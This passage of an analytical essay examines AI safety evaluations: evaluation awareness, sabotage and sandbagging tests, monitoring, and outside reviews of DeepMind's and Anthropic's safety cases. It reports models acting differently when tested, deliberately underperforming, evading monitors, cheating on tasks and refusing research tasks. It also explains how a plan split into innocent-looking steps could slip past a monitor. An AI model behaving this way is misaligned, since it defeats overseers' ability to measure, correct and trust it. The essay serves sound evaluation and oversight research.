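| tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

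Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend, and reward hacking means gaming the score instead of doing the task. Two of OpenAI's private tests gave similar results when the model was asked. The copy recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the tests in each standard group.

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues that it was being tested, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a mathematics problem as an exam question is fairly harmless, because the model should try to solve it either way.

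The 26.8% rate for scheming tests mostly reflects one test. The researchers pooled about 10,000 transcripts from 15 tests, and about 6,000 of them came from a test in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. The model stated that it was being tested in 43.7% of those 6,000 transcripts, but never did so in eight of the other tests. A pooled rate therefore depends heavily on which tests a developer runs most often.

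A monitor read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 4, how far the stated awareness had influenced the model's decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real use. These ratings are rough, because the 26.8% of transcripts counted as aware could have raised the average to only 1.07, even if all of them had been rated 4. The monitor must also have rated some transcripts above 0 that were not counted as aware.

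They are also opinions about a text. To find out whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, a researcher has to compare its behaviour in the same situation with and without that awareness. The invented case above uses recognition rates close to GPT-5.2's, but nothing in these results suggests that GPT-5.2 fails only when it does not recognise a test.

### Tests for sabotage

Evaluation awareness matters most when a test is about the model's intentions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would secretly do poor work when asked to help with AI safety research. One was Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The tests imitated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a second model playing the user and making up the tools' replies.

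The researchers found no clear sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a subset of these and judged them all to be false alarms. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning stage and 17.1% with one. The figures for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were 26.5% and 36.3%.

These figures count any mention of a possible test, however tentative. Models often raised the possibility, did the work anyway and later reasoned as though the task were real. The researchers saw no mention of a test from GPT-5, but they could not read its private reasoning, which may have contained some.

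The researchers also tried to find out whether models recognize a test by its artificial environment, such as a tool's implausible reply, or by the task itself. To separate the two, they took ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulated environment. They then showed a model one real transcript and one simulated one and asked which was the test. The best performer, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models did worse than guessing.

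The test surroundings contained few clues, but when the researchers compared the sabotage tests with real work, the models could still tell them apart. Their reasoning often mentioned that the test tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real ones. More realistic simulated tools can't remove that clue, because the test is about sensitive tasks.

Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 also refused many of the tasks, often because they objected to the purpose of the research. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the model would have done the work honestly. The finding of no sabotage therefore rests on fewer attempts than there were tests.

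### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. The company admits that many of its tests are recognisably unrealistic, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about being tested had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, mainly on how willing it was to help with misuse or harmful instructions. This finding concerns the third kind of awareness and suggests that a test may mislead more about some kinds of conduct than others.

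Anthropic nevertheless considered the problem adequately managed for Opus 4.6, partly because it had also observed the model in use inside the company and with some outside users. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and was less confident. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Since the assessment missed problems that were found by other means, it probably missed others too. METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

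In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the new estimate does not measure evaluation awareness.

In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes two further concessions by Anthropic. Models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and they may also understand more about how people monitor them. The second would weaken a common fallback in safety cases, the argument that monitoring will catch whatever the tests missed. Anthropic presents both as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are.

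### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because somebody told it to, or to avoid doing something dishonest that the test required. Kumari reports a more worrying example from Anthropic, in which a model underperforms to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it will face.

Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to models that behave differently under test. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 40% of attempts but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99% of the time. Its measured success rate would be 0.4%, and it would have about a 67% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. If it did, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate, which is really 40% when it tries. The rule assumes that the model tries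 on every attempt, but this model fails on purpose in about 99% of them.

Anthropic reported no evidence of sandbagging that would have affected its decisions about Opus 4.6. It also argued that the model was unlikely to be able to hold back on tests of mathematics and software engineering, because training had pushed it to do well at both. This argument is reasonable for those skills, but it doesn't apply to tests of sabotage, because Anthropic had not trained the model to do well at sabotage.

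One such test measured how often Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic took the low score as evidence that the model could not have concealed a dangerous goal from the other tests. But a model skilled at concealment would have more reason to do badly on this test than on any other, so the score is weakest as evidence if the model has that skill. Anthropic concedes that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out on this test and relies instead on its argument that the training was unlikely to produce a dangerous goal.

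The score may also be low because Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.6 specifically to bring out the skill. The company had no confidence in the results of a related test because it had clearly failed to get the model's best performance.

Investigators also find it hard to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. In one exercise, researchers instructed an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to show ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor found seven. One of the three it missed was passive sandbagging on research, which Anthropic says could pass for an ordinary lack of ability. Ten cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but this miss shows that a model can underperform on instruction without the auditor detecting it.

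### More realistic tests

The natural response is to make tests harder to recognise. Replaying old conversations works well for ordinary chat because the prompts come from real users. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often, and all three measures in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

To make its tests more like real use, Anthropic gave many of them the standing instructions and tools that Claude Code has in everyday internal use, modelled some scenarios on its own high-stakes work, and used a filter to reject implausible messages from simulated users. As of February, the scenarios modelled on its work drew on paragraph-length descriptions rather than full records. Kumari reports that newer ones start from real internal transcripts.

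Partial success helps less than one might expect. In the invented case, the real failure rate stays at 0.95% while the evaluator improves the tests:

| share of tests the model recognises | measured failure rate | real rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 95 |
| 90% | 0.10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.95% | 1 |

Even if the evaluator improved the tests until the model failed to recognize ten times as many of them, the true rate would still be nearly ten times the measured rate.

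The kinds of work that models already do also limit how realistic tests can be. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to sabotage safety research, so an evaluator who wants to see what it would do has to invent a scenario. Souly and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems, because the test still represents a real task of the same kind fairly if that task would make the model equally suspicious. In the hypothetical example, a model that mistook 99% of real high-stakes tasks for tests would fail 0.01% of the time in both the tests and the real tasks.

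That defence holds only while models suspect that real tasks may be tests. A later model might learn in training that companies routinely give such work to AI systems, and stop suspecting a test when it gets a real task. If it could still recognise the artificial version, it would behave differently in the test than in real use. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise their tests more easily.

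### Awareness that leaves no trace

Evaluators would like to discard the tests that a model recognised as tests and judge it on the rest. In the invented case, this would work if they knew which tests to discard. The model mistook 100 of the 10,000 tests for real use and failed about one of them, which gives the correct rate of 1%, though with a very wide margin of error.

Evaluators often have only the model's own statements to show whether it recognised a test. Suppose a model recognises 9,900 of 10,000 tests and states its suspicion in a quarter of those. Discarding that quarter removes 2,475 tests and leaves 7,525, still with about one failure, so the measured failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.013%. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested, and its researchers acknowledge that this is "far from enough"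 to settle the matter.

The results for GPT-5.2 show that a model may be able to recognize a test even if it never says so. In the eight scheming tests where GPT-5.2 never said it was being tested, another copy of the model read the transcripts and classified at least 99.6% of them as tests. The idea may not have occurred to the original model, or it may have had an effect without appearing in the reasoning.

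A change in stated awareness over time is just as ambiguous. Williams and colleagues also tracked it as a category of behaviour in real use, where it fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may suspect tests less often, or it may just say so less often.

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. Its narrower claim is that Opus 4.6 can't carry out long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down in readable form. One piece of evidence is that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not relying on a code hidden in the wording. This makes an elaborate secret plan less likely, but a model could still recognise an exam-style question without writing anything down, because doing so takes no long chain of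 reasoning.

For this reason, researchers have begun to look for awareness in a model's internal activity. They identify patterns associated with being tested, suppress them and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic ran most of its important tests on Opus 4.6 both with and without this suppression. Unofficial notes titled *Evaluation Awareness* describe similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, where internal measurements indicated awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios. According to the notes, suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

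Researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, keep the situation the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is better evidence of what awareness does than any monitor's opinion. If the behaviour changes, that is good evidence that the original test was misleading, provided that the intervention didn't disturb something else. If the behaviour stays the same, awareness may have had no effect, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong internal pattern and the model still recognised the test.

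## How reviewers find gaps in a written safety case

A developer may know about all these problems and still miss them in its own safety case, because its staff want the system to pass and may have worked on it for months. An outside reviewer can instead try to show that the system is not safe to deploy.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind researchers had published in 2025. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a combined total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

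They followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. It sets a high standard, which is that no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped to create the method, so the paper's favourable view of it is not independent. The main steps were:

1. State what the case claims, about which system, in what context and in support of which decision.
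2. Model the system and its surroundings, including the people who use and oversee it.
3. Go through the argument step by step and list the defeaters.
4. Weigh how strongly the evidence supports each claim.
5. Build counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the case does not justify deployment.

### What DeepMind claimed

The safety case is an inability argument about scheming. It relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against overseers' wishes without their noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In outline, the argument runs:

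- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, as its results on test tasks show.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and DeepMind doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals, which would be much harder.

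The reviewers first found that the top-level claim goes further than the argument supports. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument covers only harm through scheming. A misaligned model might also do damage openly, or by pursuing the wrong goal without hiding anything. The paper's abstract is more cautious than the claim, calling the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

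DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they took one from existing law and government guidance: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Using a different threshold, such as $100 million in losses, would have changed the claim they were assessing.

DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but DeepMind named no measurable change that would end its validity sooner. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the case, since a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers.

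### The missing system and its users

The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the language model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards. Earlier examples have shown that such differences in configuration can change a result substantially. DeepMind also didn't say how many copies would run at once or what would happen to the safety case after an update.

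Barrett and colleagues drew up their own model of a typical internal deployment, with eleven components. These include the person who sets the task, the person who approves the work, the software that assembles the prompt, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the procedure for responding to incidents. They say DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model. This seems a little harsh, because they also describe tests in which the model ran as an agent on a Linux computer and could edit files. But most of the situational-awareness tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model would learn about its surroundings if its memory carried over between jobs.

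DeepMind also did not say which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who could stop it if something went wrong. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean its own staff or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Chrome and Android. A retailer with the same gaps in its safety case would leave out whether the refund agent served one shop or a thousand, and whether it could pay out money by itself.

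### Twenty defeaters

Two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that it had few human results for comparison, and that AI agents might get weaker oversight than employees do.

Some of the defeaters the reviewers added concern the word "both" in the first premise. A model with no situational awareness might still do harm if its prompt contained the relevant facts. A model with little stealth might avoid detection by splitting a harmful plan into steps that each looked innocent to a monitor. In either case, the deployment supplies part of an ability that the model was supposed to need.

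Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. But if prompts can supply the awareness, only the lack of stealth offers any protection, and confidence falls to 80%. It would also fall to 80% if a single flaw, such as deliberate underperformance, would invalidate both sets of tests. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue instead that the model lacks both abilities. That conclusion would still support the safety case if one of the abilities proved unnecessary for causing harm. But it is harder to establish, because the assessor would be only 64% confident in it, given the same independent judgements.

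The reviewers also found gaps in the support for the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Its diagram labels the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. DeepMind cited expert consensus and two papers to support the need for situational awareness. The reviewers thought these supported a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the papers also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

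Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. At each company, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone having to be stealthy.

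These examples weaken DeepMind's premise less than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was under half of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a saboteur has to make a harmful change look harmless to get it through review, which takes at least some stealth. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one approved change can be enough to cause severe harm, and a saboteur who needs to get only one change through review may not need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

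### Weighing the tests

The reviewers then turned to the second premise, that the model lacks at least one of the abilities. They used confirmation theory, which judges evidence by how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = P(evidence | claim is true) ÷ P(evidence | claim is false)

The same test results can support one claim much better than another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model that cannot do the test tasks reliably would get results this poor 90% of the time, and one that can would get them 30% of the time. The ratio is 3, so an assessor who began at 50% would become 75% confident that the model cannot do the tasks. The results are weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability in deployment. A model that has the ability in deployment would still do this badly perhaps 60% of the time, because it might depend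 on memory and tools that the tests left out. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the assessor's confidence rises from 50% to 60%.

Barrett and colleagues published verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak" rather than numbers of this kind, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They also divided the question into three parts: whether the tests represent the ability, whether the model really did poorly on them, and whether that result carries over to deployment.

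| question | stealth | situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| do the tests represent the ability? | moderate support | weak support |
| did the model do poorly on them? | moderate support | moderate support |
| does it lack the ability in deployment? | weak support | weak support |

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth. The reviewers gave most weight to two, one where the model had to cover its tracks and one where it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third required a long strategy of covert rule-breaking, but a model could fail it by planning badly. The other two measured skills such as persuasion as much as stealth.

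In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. Nine such similar tests add much less evidence than nine different ones would, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total. A model might also understand its situation but fail a test because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

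The reviewers concluded that the tests give moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacks them in deployment. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them look at it from several angles, but that the grades were not directly useful. That is believable, since another pair of assessors could have chosen "mixed" instead of "weak" and nobody could have shown that they were wrong. The count of three distinct tests is easier to check and probably more persuasive.

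### Counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases against the parts of the argument that its conclusion most depends on, because a decision-maker can't tell from a list of 20 doubts which ones matter. They tried to show only that DeepMind had not yet justified saying that the model couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

One counter-case, about the tests, consists of six objections, including the narrow range of tasks and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose. The reviewers treat any one of them as enough if it is strong. One objection is that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. Under the 3/n rule, for example, it would take about three billion trials without a failure. But this objection applies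 to nearly every safety case that an AI company could write today, so it is weak evidence about the quality of DeepMind's. The complaint that DeepMind used no technique to counter deliberate underperformance is more specific, and DeepMind could address it.

Another counter-case is about human oversight. AI agents work faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine. DeepMind's own results offer some support, since models in one test swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases. Oversight also gets weaker if the models help write the monitoring software. This counter-case exposes an ambiguity that the reviewers noticed on their first reading but did not pursue. DeepMind calls its case an inability argument, but how much stealth a model needs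 depends on how good the human oversight is. If a company relaxed its oversight, the same model could become able to cause severe harm without any change in its test scores.

The last counter-case concerns the organisation. Test results do not show whether DeepMind controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, or lets safety staff overrule commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence on these matters as well as product tests.

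### The standard that the reviewers applied

The case falls well short of the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision, but the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests it played some part in a deployment decision, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 possible reasons for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation.

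How serious the gaps in DeepMind's safety case are depends largely on how the document was used. A research paper that demonstrates a way of arguing doesn't need to list the teams that will use the model, and it can leave defeaters unresolved for others to work on. Those omissions are serious if managers relied on the document to release the model across Google. Barrett and colleagues say the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind. They also call the case unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and its own possible defeaters, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the tests.

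The team members spent a week reading about the method, then each read the case alone. Between them, they noted in that first reading many of the main doubts that they later worked out in detail. They say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing descriptions before spending months on the rest.

### What access adds

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic provided the full text, including five passages it withheld from the public, and a draft of its own internal review. Anthropic's staff also answered more than two dozen questions, many through a shared chat channel. METR sent back its first review after two weeks.

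METR accepted the overall conclusion, as noted earlier, but it judged the reasoning separately from the result. Its verdicts on Anthropic's four general claims show why that is useful:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | agreement |
|---|---|---|
| its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | significant issues | mostly agrees |
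| its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | sufficient | agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | significant issues | uncertain |
| limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | significant issues | agrees |

METR agreed that the assessment found no problems but was uncertain whether it would have detected one if it existed. The lack of findings is reassuring only to the extent that the assessment could have detected a problem. Anthropic had described eight ways in which sabotage might lead to disaster, and METR fully agreed with its low risk estimate for five of them. METR only mostly agreed about the other three, because the argument for those relied on the assessment.

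METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey, and reported that none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR compared this with the model's system card, which showed that three participants had originally said such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them. METR recommended tests that could set an upper limit on what the model can do.

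METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic gave it more information. Through this access, it also learned that Anthropic's experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 would probably have scored lower without those problems. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to complete hidden side tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An outsider with only the published score could not have drawn either conclusion.

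METR also had evidence from its own measurements of how long a task the models could complete. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used identical methods to look for cheating. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against obvious dangers but weaker evidence against slow, covert sabotage, which could go on for a few weeks without causing a major incident.

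As conditions of its access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and gave Anthropic a veto over publication of the review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Because of the veto, readers have to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a much more critical review. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. Barrett and colleagues saw far less but did not need DeepMind's permission to publish.

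Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list. It is not clear that DeepMind changed anything in response to Barrett and colleagues, who gave only one round of comments on a case that was already public.

Reviewers can find gaps in a safety case's reasoning without special access. One critic, working only from Anthropic's public system card for Claude Opus 4.8, noticed that an earlier Claude model had graded some of the tests. Anthropic had checked whether this grader favoured answers labelled as Claude's, but the critic pointed out that two models with similar training could share a blind spot, which this check would not detect. The critic also questioned Anthropic's decision not to write a new risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, but the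 card showed higher scores for Opus 4.8 on two chemical and biological tests. These observations show that the argument is incomplete, but finding out whether its conclusion is wrong would require new experiments.

### The dispute over borrowed terms

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that AI companies have taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering without its rigour. Its main concern is military AI, where officials may see a familiar term and approve a system that has only a "veneer of safety".

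Khlaaf and Myers West criticise DeepMind's framework partly for describing a target "set based on a safety case", which reverses the traditional order. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, usually through legislators and regulators. Engineers then turn that decision into a target and use the safety case to show that the system meets it. At the strictest of four standard levels, for example, a protective function may fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. If a retailer instead chose its limit on wrong refunds after seeing how its agent performed, it could set the limit high enough for any agent to pass.

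Reviewers also complain that claims such as "not causing large-scale catastrophe" include no number and no definition of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem with "severe harm".

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, share much of this criticism but want to repair the practice. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They recommend that AI developers keep a log of hazards from the start of development, record what they did about each one, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. They also point out that the use of safety cases in other industries, which researchers usually cite when recommending them for AI, is relevant only if AI developers adopt the techniques those industries used.

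Even an incomplete safety case can make its assumptions visible. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written it as a separate claim and listed its intended support. If DeepMind had published only test scores and a conclusion that the model was safe, the conclusion would have relied on the same premise, but reviewers would have had no chance to find it. METR likewise noticed that Anthropic's list of key assumptions no longer included the assumption, listed in the previous year's report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards.

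The reply is a convincing defence of writing the argument down, but it doesn't answer the worry about the name. Khlaaf and Myers West say that engineers dealt with confirmation bias in safety cases long ago by using defeaters. DeepMind listed 10 defeaters but still concluded that its case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. A specialist can see that those questions are open, but an official who knows safety cases from nuclear power may assume that somebody has answered them, because a nuclear operator would have to. Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers who don't adopt any of the established techniques should find another way to describe what they are doing.

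## Designing evaluations and safety cases that stay tied to real use

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to work out for themselves which system it covered and who would use it. A developer can spare reviewers that work by limiting the safety claim to a stated configuration and operational profile. The developer can then plan the tests, release and monitoring around that claim.

### Claims with limits

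Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside. For the refund agent, the payment software belongs inside and the customers outside. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things they can't control. Engineers then state the operating context, or operational design domain.

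A developer can limit a safety claim to a particular configuration only if it can enforce that configuration. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, so the test was a poor proxy for the risk from the model once other people could modify it.

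The configuration also includes any people who check the system's work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose testing an agent together with a rule for when a human reviews its output. The developer sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest rule that appears to meet it, freezes that rule and tests it on new cases. If no rule meets the target, the agent doesn't qualify.

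They tried this with 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys failed after a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to pick out. A hospital comparing only their accuracy would have seen little difference between them. But 76% is a low target for medical work, and the result holds only while new cases resemble those in the test.

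A developer that limits a claim has to turn away or hand over whatever falls outside the limits, and the assumptions behind the claim may still be false. Paskov and colleagues recommend that evaluators document how the test environment resembles real conditions and how it differs. For each difference, the safety case needs a bridge assumption and a reason to believe it.

Writing an assumption down often makes it possible to test. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to check each refund. If each agent errs in 5% of sessions and their errors are independent, both will err in only 0.25%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested the independence assumption in 18,000 runs in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which either did. With that much overlap, the retailer's two agents would both err in about 4.7% of sessions,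 19 times as often as it had assumed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further significant difference. The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model, so the overlap may be smaller with other models.

### Oversampling dangerous situations

Reweighting a badly matched test makes its estimate less precise. A retailer that knows its operational profile before testing can use stratified sampling instead. It divides sessions into kinds, runs as many tests of each kind as it likes, and weights each kind's failure rate by that kind's share of real use.

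Suppose the engineers have cut the refund agent's failure rate in long sessions to 3 per 1,000, and photographs appear in 1% of sessions. The retailer runs 10,000 tests, a fifth of them with photographs:

| kind of session | share of use | tests | wrong refunds | rate per 1,000 | share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, no photograph | 59.4% | 4,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.59 |
| long, no photograph | 39.6% | 4,000 | 12 | 3 | 1.19 |
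| with photograph | 1% | 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

The estimated failure rate in real use, found by adding up the last column, is about 2.3 per 1,000 (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.2), which is below the limit of 5. The rate in the tests was above the limit, at 116 failures in 10,000, or 11.6 per 1,000.

A plain random sample of 10,000 sessions would have given almost the same margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary sessions. But it would have included only about 100 sessions with photographs, and 5 failures among those would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Testing 2,000 such sessions narrows that range to about 4% to 6%, so the retailer can work out in advance how the overall failure rate would change if customers sent more photographs. That rate would reach 5 per 1,000 when photographs made up about 6.6% of sessions.

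Stratified sampling helps much more when nearly all the danger lies in one kind of session. Suppose the retailer worries about wrong refunds of more than £500, and its payment software blocks any refund larger than the price of the order, so only orders above £500 can cause the problem. If they make up 1% of sessions and the agent mishandles 2% of them, a random sample of 2,000 sessions has about a 67% chance of containing no such failure. If all 2,000 tests involve orders above £500, the retailer should see about 40 failures. Multiplying that 2% failure rate by the orders' 1% share of sessions gives an overall rate of 0.2 failures per 1,000 sessions, with a margin from about 0.14 to 0.26.

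The correction works only if the tests within each kind are typical of that kind. If staff pick the blurriest photographs they can find, the 5% failure rate will be higher than the true rate for ordinary photographs, and weighting by kind can't fix that. Stratified sampling also can't target a danger that nobody has thought of, so the retailer should still draw some tests at random from all its sessions.

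### Planting known failures

An evaluation that reports few failures may have missed many. Evaluators can check by planting known failures in the test system and counting how many the evaluation finds. The retailer could put 200 wrong refunds into its test sessions, including some where the transcript looks right but the payment record is wrong. If the grader catches 190 of them, its estimated detection rate is 95%, with an uncertainty range of about 91% to 98%.

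In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using this method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If testers find 80% of the planted bugs and 40 natural ones, the program probably had about 50 natural bugs, of which 10 remain. The calculation assumes that natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones.

There is good reason to doubt this, because people can plant only the failures they can imagine, and they have usually imagined the same ones when writing the tests. Development has also already removed most of the natural failures that are easy to find. If testers find only 40% of natural bugs, the 40 they found are out of a total of 100, and 60 remain, which is six times the estimate from the planted bugs.

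The problem may be worse for AI models. A model instructed to misbehave may do so in every session, whereas a natural failure may appear once in 1,000 sessions and look different each time. An evaluation that misses planted failures is probably weak, but one that finds them all may still miss natural ones. The three instructed behaviours that Anthropic's automated auditor missed are therefore more informative than the seven it found.

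Real failures from earlier versions make fairer test cases than invented ones, though they include only failures that somebody found. The retailer can also have staff reread photograph sessions that the grader passed, because photograph sessions fail far more often than most. Reading a random selection of all sessions would take far too long, since the grader would miss perhaps one wrong refund in 1,000 sessions. Staff who reread 300 passed photograph sessions should find about one wrong refund if the grader catches 95% of them, and about seven if it catches only 70%.

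### Releasing in stages

Every test before release uses an imitation of real use. A staged release starts with a small amount of real use under close supervision and expands only if the results are good enough. After pausing internal access to its long-running model in July 2026, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. By November, it had divided the process into research, internal use and public release. The research stage relies mostly on isolation and monitoring for protection, because the developer knows least about the model's behaviour then.

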